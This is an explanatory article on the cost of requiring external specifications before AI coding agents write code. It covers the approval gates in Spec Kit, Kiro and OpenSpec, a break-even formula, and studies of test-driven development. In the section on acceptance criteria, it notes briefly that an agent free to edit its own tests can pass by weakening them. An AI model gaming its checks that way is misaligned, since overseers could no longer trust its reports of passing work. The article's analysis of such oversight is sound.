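# The productivity cost of specification-first oversight for AI coding agents

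## What it means to require a specification before an agent writes code

An AI coding agent, such as Cursor, Claude Code or OpenHands, uses a language model to plan, edit, run and test code in a repository (a project's files and their history) with little human intervention. After a developer types a request, the agent searches for the relevant files, makes a plan, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It then submits the finished change, often as a pull request (a proposed set of edits that a person can accept, send back or reject). In the least structured way of working, which programmers call vibe coding, the developer directs the agent by chat and judges its output as it arrives.

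Specification-first oversight is a rule that an agent may implement a change only after an external specification exists. A specification, or spec, is a statement, written before the code, of what a change must do and how to check that it does so. It is external if a person or system other than the implementing agent has written or approved it. Until an external spec exists, the agent may read the repository and write documents, but it may not start on the code.

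The current practice closest to the rule is spec-driven development (SDD), in which developers guide agents with written specs, plans and task lists kept as files. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found spec files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories. SDD is broader than the rule because a spec file can exist without anyone having approved it.

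Software engineers have held for five decades that a specification should precede and govern the code. Agarwal and colleagues trace this idea from the waterfall model, which puts requirements, design, coding and testing in a fixed order, through the spiral model and Scrum, which work in repeated rounds, to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering (the discipline of working out and recording what a system must do). Throughout, specs took a lot of work to write, went stale as systems changed, and were hard to trace to the code that satisfied them. Coding agents can now work from ordinary prose, so a spec no longer needs a formal notation, and they can draft one in minutes.

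### One feature as a request, a spec and a test

Suppose a team wants a password-reset link that works once and expires after 30 minutes. If a developer asks the agent only to "add a forgot-password link to the login page", the agent has to choose how long the link lasts, how many times it works, whether a second request cancels the first link, and what to show someone who enters an unknown email address. Its choices will probably look reasonable, and the developer may not discover the wrong ones until late. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) makes the same point with the prompt "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements.

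A short spec closes some of those gaps:

> A user who has forgotten their password can ask for a reset link by email. The link works once and expires 30 minutes after the system sends it. Changes to two-factor login are out of scope. **Given** a reset link that the system sent 31 minutes ago, **when** the user tries to set a new password with it, **then** the system refuses and the old password still works.

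The second paragraph is an acceptance criterion, a concrete condition that decides whether the team accepts the finished change. Its Given/When/Then form (a starting state, an event, an expected outcome) comes from behaviour-driven development, an earlier method in which teams wrote such scenarios in near-natural language and ran them as tests. As a test in Python, the criterion might look like this:

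```python
def test_expired_link_is_refused(user, clock):
    link = request_reset(user)
    clock.advance(minutes=31)
    assert set_password(link, "new-secret").refused
    assert can_log_in(user, "old-secret")
```

A computer can run the test after every edit and report pass or fail, but the test covers less than the prose specification. It would still pass if an agent broke the feature so that every link failed immediately. The team therefore also needs a test that a link still works after 29 minutes and another for the second use of a link.

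Prose specs can cover anything, but someone has to interpret them. Executable tests need no interpretation, but they check only the cases their author thought of. Property-based tests cover more cases because the developer states a general rule, such as "the system refuses any link older than 30 minutes", and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to look for a violation. Kiro, Amazon's spec-driven development (SDD) tool, derives such rules from its written requirements, though running the tests is optional by default. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* states that the results are evidence of correctness but not formal verification.

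A machine-checked formal spec goes further. It states the rule in mathematical language, and a program then checks a proof that the code, or a model of it, obeys the rule in every case. For the reset link, the condition for every link *l* and time *t* would be:

accept(*l*, *t*) ⇒ *t* − sent(*l*) ≤ 30 minutes, and no one has used *l* before *t*

A system that refuses every link would satisfy even this formula, so someone still has to judge whether the formula captures what the team wanted. The SDD tools below work mostly with prose and tests.

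### Where the tools stop the agent

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit from GitHub that adds a series of commands to a developer's existing agent. GitHub launched it in September 2025 with four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement). The full path in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* now has nine steps, here applied to the reset link:

1. **Constitution.** The developer supplies principles for the whole project, for instance that the server must validate all user input. Every later step has to respect them.
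2. **Specify.** The developer describes the feature in plain language, leaving out the technology, and the agent drafts the spec.
3. **Clarify.** The agent asks about whatever the draft leaves open, such as whether a second request cancels the first link, and works the answers into the spec.
4. **Plan.** The developer names the technology and architecture. The agent writes the design documents, which might say where to store each link's time of sending.
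5. **Checklist.** The agent generates questions about the quality of the requirements. Ticking them off is the reviewer's job.
6. **Tasks.** The agent breaks the design into a list of tasks ordered by dependency.
7. **Analyze.** The agent compares spec, plan and tasks and reports conflicts and gaps, for example that no task covers single use. It changes nothing at this step.
8. **Implement.** The agent looks at the checklists, asks before proceeding if any box is still empty, and then works through the task list.
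9. **Converge.** The agent compares the code with the spec, plan and tasks and adds new tasks for anything missing. The developer repeats the last two steps until no gaps remain.

For smaller features GitHub suggests a shorter path without the constitution, clarify, checklist and analyze steps.

The agent does nearly all the drafting, and the person decides whether to continue. Spec Kit also ships an automated version that runs specify, plan, tasks and implement in sequence, with two gates where it pauses for a person's approval, one after the spec and one after the plan. Rejection at either gate aborts the run. There is no gate between the task list and the code. A team can also remove the gates. GitHub's *Workflows* includes an example, "skip-plan-review", that replaces the second gate with a command that needs no human response.

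Requiring a specification before an agent writes code does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, an October 2025 article on martinfowler.com, Böckeler describes a trial of Spec Kit in which the agent's own research notes listed classes that already existed in the code. The agent later mistook these notes for a new specification and generated the classes again. Models have improved a good deal since then, but when Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, most still reported that code and spec diverged. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "implementation drift" for cases where the agent departs from the spec while implementing it.

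Kiro uses three files. It drafts `requirements.md` from the developer's prompt and waits for the developer to confirm the requirements before writing `design.md`. It then writes `tasks.md`, which the developer reviews before starting the work. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* prescribes a sentence pattern called EARS for the requirements, in which the example would read "WHEN a user submits a reset link more than 30 minutes after the system sent it, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the link." A separate template for bug fixes records current, expected and unchanged behaviour. In a mode without approval gates, the developer answers clarifying questions at the start and Kiro produces all three files in one pass. Kiro's *Quick Spec* recommends the gated version for work that is compliance-sensitive, high-stakes or unfamiliar.

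OpenSpec is looser by design. One command makes the agent draft a proposal, the requirements with their scenarios, a design and a task list in a folder for that change. A second command makes it implement the tasks. A third archives the folder and merges the new requirements into a standing set of specs that describe how the system currently behaves. Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* advertises both agreement before any code exists and "no rigid phase gates" in the same list. The developer can run the second command without reading the proposal.

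Spec Kit's automated workflow and Kiro's standard workflow ask for approval before the agent writes code. Quick Spec and OpenSpec guarantee only that a spec document exists. That spec becomes external if the developer reads and accepts it before letting the agent continue.

### What happens to the spec after the code is finished

The tools also differ in how long teams keep the spec, and Böckeler sorts the approaches into three levels. In *spec-first* work, the team writes a careful spec and uses it for the task at hand. In *spec-anchored* work, the team keeps the spec afterwards and edits it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit only the spec, and a tool regenerates the code. If reset links later need to last 60 minutes, a spec-first team writes a new spec for that change, a spec-anchored team updates the old spec along with the code, and a spec-as-source team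 changes the number in the spec and regenerates the code.

Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first. Of the three tools in the article, only Tessl explicitly aimed to go further, and repeated builds from the same Tessl spec produced different code. Böckeler compares spec-as-source to model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from formal models. It was never widely adopted for business applications because of its overhead and constraints. The tools had changed by mid-2026. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro then kept a current spec for each feature, OpenSpec kept both current specs and a record of past changes, and Spec Kit left the choice to the team.

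Spec decay occurs when a spec kept after its task is finished becomes wrong because the code has changed and the spec has not. If the spec gives 30 minutes and the agent builds 60, that is implementation drift. If the team later settles on 60 but leaves the spec at 30, the spec has decayed. An automated check can reveal the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide whether the spec or the code is wrong.

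### Why the agent should not set its own acceptance criteria

An agent might misread the request and start the 30 minutes when the user first opens the link, instead of when the system sends it. An unopened link in an old mailbox would then stay valid for years. If the same agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, all three contain the mistake and every test passes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that one misunderstanding can spread this way. An agent that is free to edit its own criteria can also succeed by weakening them. An external criterion helps because whoever wrote or approved it is less likely to have made the same mistake as the agent.

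In practice the spec is less independent than the word "external" suggests, because agents draft most specs and people only review them. GitHub describes the division of labour this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Review can work well when the draft is short, because a wrong starting point for the 30 minutes is easier to spot in one line of prose than in several files of code. Such mistakes are harder to spot in a long draft. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements document with four user stories and 16 acceptance criteria. Having a second agent review the spec may technically satisfy the rule, but it removes the step where a person decides what the system should do. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. That seems to be the minimum the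 rule must require to count as human oversight.

### Writing the test first

Test-driven development (TDD) applies the same order on a smaller scale. The programmer writes a failing test, such as the one for the expired link, then writes code that passes it, tidies the code, and repeats the cycle every few minutes. Studies of TDD usually compare it with test-last development, in which the programmer writes the tests after the code. A test written first is a small executable spec, so research on TDD is relevant here.

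Test-driven development (TDD) is an imperfect match for specification-first oversight because the same programmer normally writes both the test and the code. A study of TDD therefore measures the effect of writing the test first, but not the added effect of having someone else write the criteria.

### What to count

Overhead means the extra human time, waiting time and tokens that the specification step adds. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, in which providers measure and bill a model's use. Work on AI safety has a broader term, alignment tax, for the performance, time or money given up to make an AI system safer or easier to oversee, and this overhead is one instance of it. It has five parts:

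- **Authoring:** the time a person spends describing the change, answering the agent's questions and correcting its drafts.
- **Spec review:** the time and attention that reading and approving the documents takes, in addition to any later review of the code.
- **Tokens:** what the agent uses to write the documents and to read them again while coding. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues reported two to three times as many tokens as with direct prompting.
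- **Waiting:** the delay while the agent drafts and while the draft sits in a reviewer's queue. The same team found that its runs took about twice as long.
- **Upkeep:** the work of keeping a retained spec true as the code changes, or the confusion that follows if nobody does.

Reliability has no single measure either, and studies that report "better code" can mean quite different things by it.

| Measure | What it counts | In the reset example |
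|---|---|---|
| External quality | How well the finished program behaves, usually the share of independent tests it passes | 9 of 10 tests on reset links pass |
| Task success | Whether the change passes every test set for the task | One failure, so the task counts as failed |
| Regressions | Behaviour that worked before the change and fails after it | Ordinary login stops working |
| Later defects | Faults that surface after the team has accepted the change | A user reports that an old link still works |
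| Rework | Time spent correcting or redoing code that the team had treated as finished | A developer rewrites the expiry check a week later |

The first two measures depend heavily on where the tests come from. Tests derived from the spec show whether the agent followed it, so they will pass a faithful implementation of a mistaken spec. Tests written by someone who knows what the users needed can also catch the mistake in the spec. Researchers can collect the test-based measures within minutes of the agent finishing, but later defects and rework may take weeks or months to appear, and that data has to come from teams working on real projects.

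## How to reckon when a specification repays its cost

A specification costs time before the agent starts, and whatever it saves comes later. To compare the two, a team can put everything in hours, converting token bills at a developer's hourly rate. On average the spec pays when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* + *S* > *A* + *R* + *T* + *U*

On the left, *p*₀ is the chance of a late defect without the spec, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *D* is the cost of one such defect. *S* is the correction and review time the spec saves before the team accepts the change. The terms on the right are authoring (*A*), spec review (*R*), the extra agent cost (*T*, which covers tokens and any waiting that holds someone up) and upkeep (*U*).

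Suppose, using invented figures, that a spec for the password-reset link adds 1 hour of overhead in all, saves half an hour of correcting and reviewing, and cuts the chance of a late defect from 20% to 12%. That leaves half an hour to recover, so the spec breaks even if a late defect takes up 0.5 ÷ 0.08 = 6.25 hours. Over 100 features like this one, specs would take a net 50 hours and prevent eight defects. If a late defect takes up 10 hours, the spec saves 1.3 hours on average for the hour it took, but if a defect takes up only 2 hours, the spec saves 0.66 hours and is not worth writing.

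The break-even threshold depends heavily on figures that few teams know. If the chance of a defect falls by only 4 percentage points, the threshold doubles to 12.5 hours. If instead the spec saves 54 minutes of correction rather than 30, the threshold drops to 1.25 hours.

Müller and Padberg built an earlier model of this kind in *About the Return on Investment of Test-Driven Development*. They assumed that writing tests first slows a team down but leaves fewer defects, and that each leftover defect takes 10 hours to fix. With their example figures, a team that becomes 10% less productive breaks even if it removes about 4 percentage points more of its defects during development. A team that becomes 70% less productive loses money even if it removes 80 points more. Team size, project size and salaries cancel out. Müller and Padberg also call the effort of fixing a defect a minor influence,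 but the benefit in their formula is proportional to it. If each defect took 5 hours to fix, the team that is 10% less productive would need a gain of nearly 9 points to break even.

### Whether late defects really cost more

Programmers commonly believe that a mistake costs far more to fix in finished code than in the requirements. McConnell (2001) explains in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of documentation. Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made the idea famous with a curve, based on 1970s projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, that shows the cost of a fix in a large project rising about a hundredfold. Boehm and Basili (2001) still wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive.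 But they put the ratio nearer 5 for small, noncritical systems, and noted that good architecture flattens the curve by confining most fixes to small modules.

Some of the other evidence is very weak. One widely copied chart credits its ratios to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". *Rubric*, a set of notes on the claim, traces the ratios to course notes from 1981, and *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021) reports that nobody has found a study behind the chart. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) followed the citations back and found that nearly all led to Boehm's book or related work.

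Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their time by the minute, and found no consistent rise. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, had earlier averaged the figures in older studies and found a steep rise.

| Where the team finds the defect | Wagner: mean time to remove a defect | Menzies and colleagues: median time to resolve a requirements issue |
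|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| Unit test | 3.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Integration test | 5.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| System test | 8.4 hours | 24 minutes |
| After delivery | 27 hours | no data |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Wagner pooled defects of every kind and gave each published figure equal weight. Defects that survive until system test may also be harder to fix. The times in the right-hand column vary so widely that the apparent rise could be noise. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, whose personal reviews and group inspections may keep late fixes quick.

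For the reset link, the result depends on which column is used. If a late defect takes about 8 hours to fix, the spec just makes up the time it takes. If the fix takes 33 minutes, the spec falls well short. It would still fall short at 126 minutes, and only one in ten requirements issues found in system test took longer than that. So if the team's own testing would catch the mistake anyway, the spec has to make up most of its hour by saving correction time.

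A defect that reaches users is more expensive. Wagner's figure of 27 hours excludes two extreme values (the full range is 3.9 to 250 hours) and covers only the repair. Wagner counts the effects of the failure separately, such as support, compensation and annoyed customers, and found hardly any published figures for them. With a password reset, these effects could cost far more than the repair, because an old link in a stolen mailbox lets a stranger into the account. According to Computer Things, the research tentatively supports the view that some late bugs cost more, mostly design problems such as features that interfere with each other. That seems about right, and it makes a hundredfold multiplier a poor default for an ordinary change.

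Nobody has yet shown how far any of this carries over to agents. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, expects late fixes to cost even more than before, because no one on the team wrote the agent's code and whoever fixes it must study it first. Berry starts from a tenfold factor, the median of a table in a 2010 NASA report. Menzies and colleagues had checked that table and found that only one of its nine sources, Boehm's book, used real project data. Berry also assumes that people fix the code, but they now hand much of that work to agents.

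*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of a change across 189 files, asserts that fixing a defect in the spec takes a paragraph, while fixing it later takes a set of linked code changes. It offers no comparison to support this, and the one design decision that changed after release affected a single source file and its tests. Early defects might also cause later ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) grouped agents' failures in long chains of requests by the number of unresolved defects underlying each request. The requests with many unresolved defects came late, in runs that were already failing, so the grouping cannot show that the earlier defects caused the later failures.

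### Farrag's argument from transaction costs

In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) bases an argument for stricter specs on transaction-cost economics, Oliver Williamson's theory of why firms leave some dealings to the market and govern others through detailed contracts or direct control. Farrag treats each request to a coding agent as a transaction and examines three of its attributes.

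- **Asset specificity** is high when code has little value outside its own domain and codebase. Such code depends on conventions that an agent may not guess, and replacing it is expensive, so both *p*₀ and *D* go up.
- **Behavioural uncertainty** is the unpredictability of the output. The same prompt can produce different programs, some of which call functions that do not exist. This also raises *p*₀. Farrag infers that complex tasks need specs that a machine can check.
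- **Frequency** spreads fixed costs. Developers call on AI tools dozens or hundreds of times a day, so a set of project-wide principles soon repays the effort of writing it.

The frequency argument holds for project principles, templates and test pipelines, but not for the spec for an individual feature, which someone has to write and read afresh each time. Farrag estimates that writing a spec for a medium-sized feature takes 45 to 90 minutes, and that each emergency fix avoided saves a senior engineer 2 to 4 hours of rework. On those figures alone, specs would have to prevent between 19 and 75 emergency fixes per 100 features to save as much time as they take to write. Few teams are likely to have that many to prevent, so most of the benefit would have to come from *S*.

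Williamson's theory also assumes that the other party may cheat. Farrag grants that a code generator has no self-interest, but argues that its unpredictable output calls for the same contracts and monitoring as cheating does. The comparison holds only partly, because a prose spec can't deter an agent the way a contract deters a supplier who would lose money by breaking it. The spec only informs the agent, so a test or a reviewer has to stop a bad change. When errors are random, developers can also generate the change several times and compare the results, which works less well against cheating.

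In practice, Farrag recommends strict specs only for some tasks. A self-contained change to new code needs only a review afterwards if a defect would be cosmetic. A self-contained change to mature code needs a prose description and some targeted tests. Changes that cut across modules need an approved, checkable spec before the agent starts, and work on authentication, payments or personal data needs project-wide security rules. The reset link belongs in that strictest group. Since the guide sorts tasks largely by the consequences of failure, it is mostly consistent with the break-even condition.

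### Is the specification the binding constraint?

Farrag also makes a much stronger claim, that "specification discipline, not model capability, is the binding constraint" on dependable AI-assisted software. If that is right, better specs should raise reliability even with the same model, while upgrading only the model should do little. Farrag's evidence, a review of 67 sources by a single research team and a pilot without a control group, cannot separate the effect of better specs from that of better models. Farrag acknowledges that the models may have improved during the pilot.

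*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) comes closer to a test because its experiment varied only the spec. When agents received only a bare user story for five programming tasks, the solve rate fell by 1.9 percentage points (90% credible interval from a fall of 7.4 to a rise of 3.6) and cost rose by about 30%. On these tasks, the fuller spec saved money and made little visible difference to reliability. But the tasks came from well-known open-source projects such as Django and Astropy, whose conventions were probably in the models' training data.

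Zietsman (2026) looked at conventions that the code does not reveal. In the last of three small experiments, four models each reviewed five functions five times without a spec. Each function had one planted bug. One function had the fuel-reserve rules for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Gemini caught this every time, and the other three models never did. All four missed a rule that certain medical codes cannot be a patient's principal diagnosis. Given/When/Then scenarios caught all five bugs, but whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

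A capable model can therefore supply a missing fact without a spec if the fact is public, and current models can supply more such facts than those of early 2026. No model's training covers an unpublished decision, such as whether this team wants its links to last 30 minutes or 60. Farrag's claim is plausible for such decisions but too strong as a general rule. In the formula, a better model lowers *p*₀, which reduces the maximum risk that a spec can remove. If the chance of a late defect in the reset link were 10% without the spec and 6% with it, the break-even cost would double to 12.5 hours.

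### Late discoveries, wrong specs and cheap repairs

People often find out what they need only by using something. Boehm and Basili observe that interactive systems turn out better when requirements emerge from prototypes, and they warn against counting the resulting changes as avoidable defects. The reset team might learn from its first users that some company mail filters hold messages for 40 minutes, so that links arrive already expired. A spec written beforehand would have contained the same expiry time, and someone would now have to revise the spec as well as the code. Another half hour of upkeep raises the break-even cost to 12.5 hours, and the spec would probably prevent fewer defects. For exploratory work, an essay published by O'Reilly suggests specifying boundaries instead of outcomes: what must hold, what must not happen, and which decisions a person has to make.

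Berry warns against starting to program before the requirements are complete. If 10% of the code then has to change, and each change takes ten times the original work, the early start doubles the total work. This conclusion depends on the tenfold factor. With a factor of 2 or 3, near the top of what Menzies and colleagues measured, the work increases by 20% to 30%, which can be worthwhile for learning what users want.

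A failure caused by a mistake in the spec is harder to diagnose, as the O'Reilly essay points out, because the code looks coherent. Such mistakes bring *p*₁ closer to *p*₀ and raise *D*. If the reset spec lowered the chance of a late defect only from 20% to 18%, the break-even cost would be 25 hours. Closer review of the spec helps, but it adds to *R*. The essay proposes having a second agent look for faults in the draft before a person reads it. That may expose contradictions and gaps, but Zietsman's objection to AI code review applies here too, because models with similar training tend to share blind spots and the second agent has no independent record of what the team wanted.

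The newest objection is that mistakes are now cheap to fix, so a team may as well give the agent a rough goal and correct whatever comes back. Current prices partly support this. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired rule violations in defective pull requests for an average of $0.06 to $0.91 per change, depending on the model, or $0.17 to $1.73 with an external checker. Those sums buy at most a few minutes of a developer's time. Suppose the 10-hour defect in the reset link takes 8 hours to repair and 2 hours to deal with affected users. If an agent cuts the repair to 1 hour, *D* falls to 3 hours and the spec no longer saves time overall.

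The O'Reilly essay replies that the rough-goal approach involves hidden work, because someone still has to judge every attempt, clarify the request and look for the next gap. The time this takes belongs in *S* and may be large. Regenerating code may also require a spec anyway. *SDAD* (2026), a proposal for organising spec-driven work, suggests comparing the cost of patching code by hand with the cost of regenerating a module from a corrected spec. A team without a spec would first have to work out what the module was for.

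### When specs and rework both become cheaper

Agents reduce some terms on both sides of the inequality more than others, so the answer can change. Drafting, coding and repair take much less effort, but a person still needs time to read a spec and decide whether it is right, and a failure that reaches users does as much harm as before.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the overhead for the reset link drops from 1 hour to 24 minutes, nearly all of it reading, and the correction time saved drops from 30 minutes to 12. The break-even cost is then 2.5 hours. With agents doing the repairs, most of that has to come from consequences such as support calls, customers who cannot log in or a stolen account. A fault in an internal report will seldom reach that total, but a fault in login or payments easily can, so agents that reduce overhead this way strengthen the case for a spec for those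 features.

A team's choice of measure can hide this. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists several measures, including cost per pull request, cost per merged pull request and cost per change without an escaped defect, and leaves open which is best. Cost per merged pull request can include everything on the right-hand side of the inequality except later upkeep, but it leaves out *D* because late defects appear after the merge. A team that judges its specs by this measure will undervalue those that prevent expensive failures.

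## Studies of human programmers who write tests first

To use the break-even condition, a team must know how much a specification step slows its work and how many defects the step prevents. Researchers have collected such figures for human programmers since the early 2000s by studying test-driven development (TDD). These studies are probably the longest record of what happens when people must state a checkable requirement before writing the code.

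Studies of test-driven development (TDD) have found very different effects on external quality. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 earlier studies. Twenty measured an improvement with TDD, seven measured a decline and one measured no difference. The other eight described an improvement but gave no usable figures. The measured effects range from 39% worse to 267% better.

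The results depend heavily on what the comparison group did. In 29 of the 36 studies, that group wrote the whole program before testing it, which Santos, Vegas and colleagues call the waterfall approach. In five, it used *iterative test-last* development, in which the programmer writes a small piece of code and tests it before starting the next. This also produces tests and proceeds in small steps, so it differs from TDD only in the order. Three of those five studies found a difference of at most 4%. Another, a case study that lasted only days, reported a 96% improvement, and the fifth gave no number.

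### Experiments that change only the order

In an early experiment by George and Williams, pairs of professionals who used TDD produced programs of 18% higher quality but were 14% less productive than the comparison group. However, the comparison group had put off testing until the end, and most of them then skipped it. To avoid this problem, Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, designed an experiment in which both groups had to test as they went.

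Researchers taught unit testing to third-year students at the Politecnico di Torino and asked them to write a program that keeps score in a bowling game, adding small features in a fixed order. One group wrote each test before the code it covered, and the other wrote the code for a whole feature and then its tests. The researchers scored the programs with their own hidden tests, which contained more than 350 checks. Thirty-five students took part, but 11 dropped out or never handed in a final version, which left 11 in the test-first group and 13 in the test-last group.

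| Measure | Difference in means | Difference in medians | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per hour | Test-first 52% higher | Test-first 100% higher | Yes, at a lenient 10% threshold |
| Features delivered per hour | Test-first 28% higher | Test-first 21% higher | No |
| Quality of the delivered features | Test-last 2% higher | Test-last 10% higher | No |

With so few students, a 28% difference in productivity could easily be due to chance. The difference in tests is less likely to be, but it shrinks from 52% to 28% without the two students in the test-last group who wrote no tests.

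Erdogmus and colleagues also found that, in both groups, students who wrote more tests per hour delivered more features per hour. The number of tests accounted for about 60% of the variation in productivity. They infer that writing tests first leads to more tests, and that more tests lead to faster work. The second inference is doubtful because both measures divide by the same number of hours, so a student who worked fast would score high on both even if writing tests did not speed up the work.

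Santos, Vegas and colleagues later studied the same question with far more people, running 12 experiments at eight universities and four companies with 411 participants, 59 of them professionals. None had used TDD or iterative test-last development before. Participants had two and a half hours for each task, usually the bowling program or one that steers a vehicle around obstacles on a grid. The researchers measured the share of about 50 hidden tests that each program passed.

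The participants did slightly better with iterative test-last development than with TDD, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quality of the professionals' work dropped more under TDD than the quality of the students' work did. Santos, Vegas and colleagues suggest that professionals may resist a new method more, or that their quality may have had more room to drop because they did better with the test-last method. The company courses always taught TDD second, so any effect of practice should have favored TDD. In one university experiment, half of the participants used the two methods in the opposite order, and the order made no apparent difference.

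Two reports on experiments inside companies give conflicting results. For *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018), Santos, Järvinen and colleagues trained 33 programmers at three sites of the security company F-Secure and one site of the telecommunications company Bittium. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that their programs passed.

| Site | Participants | Iterative test-last | TDD |
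|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure, Helsinki | 6 | 31% | 18% |
| F-Secure, Kuala Lumpur | 11 | 22% | 14% |
| F-Secure, Oulu | 7 | 16% | 17% |
| Bittium | 9 | 15% | 2% |

Across the four experiments combined, TDD scored 7 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant at any single site. The scores are so low that most participants must have had little working code after two and a quarter hours. The experiments therefore measured how quickly people get started with an unfamiliar method at least as much as the quality of finished work.

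At Paf, a gaming company, 15 people attended a similar course, and TDD performed slightly better than both iterative test-last development and the programmers' usual way of working. Santos, Spisak and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation*, considered the gain too small to recommend that Paf switch. When they pooled the Paf data with published experiments, TDD again performed slightly better than iterative test-last development, the reverse of the result from the 12 experiments. Small differences in both directions are what one would expect if the order of writing tests and code had little effect on beginners' short programs.

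### The length of the work cycle

TDD changes more than the order of work. It also makes programmers work in short, regular cycles, and this might be what helps. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the two. They ran four five-day workshops for 39 professionals at a Finnish security company and an Estonian online entertainment company. A plug-in recorded each programmer's actions and divided the work into cycles, each of which ended when all the tests passed. For each of 82 sessions the researchers calculated four figures:

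- the length of the typical cycle
- how much the cycles varied in length
- the share of cycles that began with a test
- the share of cycles spent on refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does

They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each figure relates to the outcome while holding the others constant. Each extra minute in a programmer's typical cycle was associated with a quality score about a third of a percentage point lower. A programmer whose cycles lasted 8 minutes would score about 14 points higher than one whose cycles lasted 50, but shortening cycles below the usually recommended five to ten minutes would gain little. More regular cycles were also associated with higher quality, though the evidence for this was weaker. The share of cycles that began with a test added so little explanatory power that the procedure for selecting variables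 dropped it from the models of both quality and productivity.

More refactoring was associated with lower quality, contrary to what TDD's supporters would expect. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues suspect that programmers added new, untested features while refactoring, which the plug-in could not distinguish from pure refactoring.

They conclude that programmers may choose either order as long as they keep their steps small and steady. There are reasons to be careful with the advice about steps. The models explain only about 12% of the variation in quality and 10% of that in productivity. A cycle also ends only when every test passes, so a programmer who gets stuck will have a long cycle, and long cycles may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. An earlier study by Müller and Höfer adds to this suspicion, since experts and novices differed mainly in the length and regularity of their cycles.

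The evidence about the order of writing tests and code is somewhat better. Pančur and Ciglarič ran two controlled experiments in which both groups worked in steps of similar size, and found no effect of order on quality or productivity. They suspect that test-driven development did well in earlier studies because the comparison groups worked in much larger steps.

### What the meta-analysis says about industry

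Rafique and Misic (2013) combined the results of 27 studies in a meta-analysis, *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*. Overall, they found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. However, the quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones.

Two later papers, *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Romano and colleagues, 2018) and *An Empirical Assessment on Affective Reactions of Novice Developers* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2019), put the number of studies at 25 and describe the combination of better quality and lower productivity as a finding about academic participants. A manager who read only these summaries might conclude that professionals don't lose productivity, but the original abstract reports a larger loss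 in industry than in academia.

Other summaries of the same meta-analysis separate its results by comparison group. According to Santos, Spisak and colleagues, TDD led to better quality than waterfall but worse quality than iterative test-last development. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues add that the lower quality appeared in academic studies. They also report that TDD was slightly less productive than waterfall and slightly more productive than iterative test-last development.

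The two ways of dividing the studies probably overlap. Of the 19 studies with professionals in the list by Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 16 used a waterfall comparison. Professionals may therefore seem to gain more from TDD, and to lose more productivity, partly because researchers compared them with colleagues who tested late or very little. In the meta-analysis, productivity fell further in studies where the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group did, which supports this explanation.

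### Four teams at IBM and Microsoft

The most favourable results come from teams working on real products. Nagappan, Maximilien, Bhat and Williams (2008) compared one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used TDD with similar teams that did not. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each pair worked on the same product, used the same languages and technologies, and reported to the same higher-level manager. In the results, which Kelly reproduces in *Study on benefits of TDD*, the TDD teams had fewer pre-release defects for the same amount of code: 39% fewer at IBM, 62% in Windows, 76% at MSN and 91% in Visual Studio.

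The evidence on development time is much weaker. The often quoted 15% to 35% increase in initial development time with TDD is a subjective estimate by management. Nobody timed two teams building the same thing. It was also only the teams' opinion that lower maintenance costs made up for the extra time.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show whether TDD saved time overall, because the published defect figures are only ratios. Suppose that a thousand lines of code take 100 hours to write, that TDD adds 25 hours, and that it prevents 60% of defects. If the comparison team has 10 defects per thousand lines, TDD prevents six of them and breaks even when each defect takes 4.2 hours to deal with. If the team has only two, TDD breaks even at 21 hours per defect. Wagner's average for a defect found in system testing is 8.4 hours, so TDD would save time in the first case and lose time in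 the second.

No one assigned the teams to TDD at random, and a team that chooses a demanding method may well be more careful in other ways. The comparison teams' testing habits also matter. In Microsoft's *Test driven development is good*, a developer whose MSN project was one of the cases describes the alternative to TDD as "just hacking out code".

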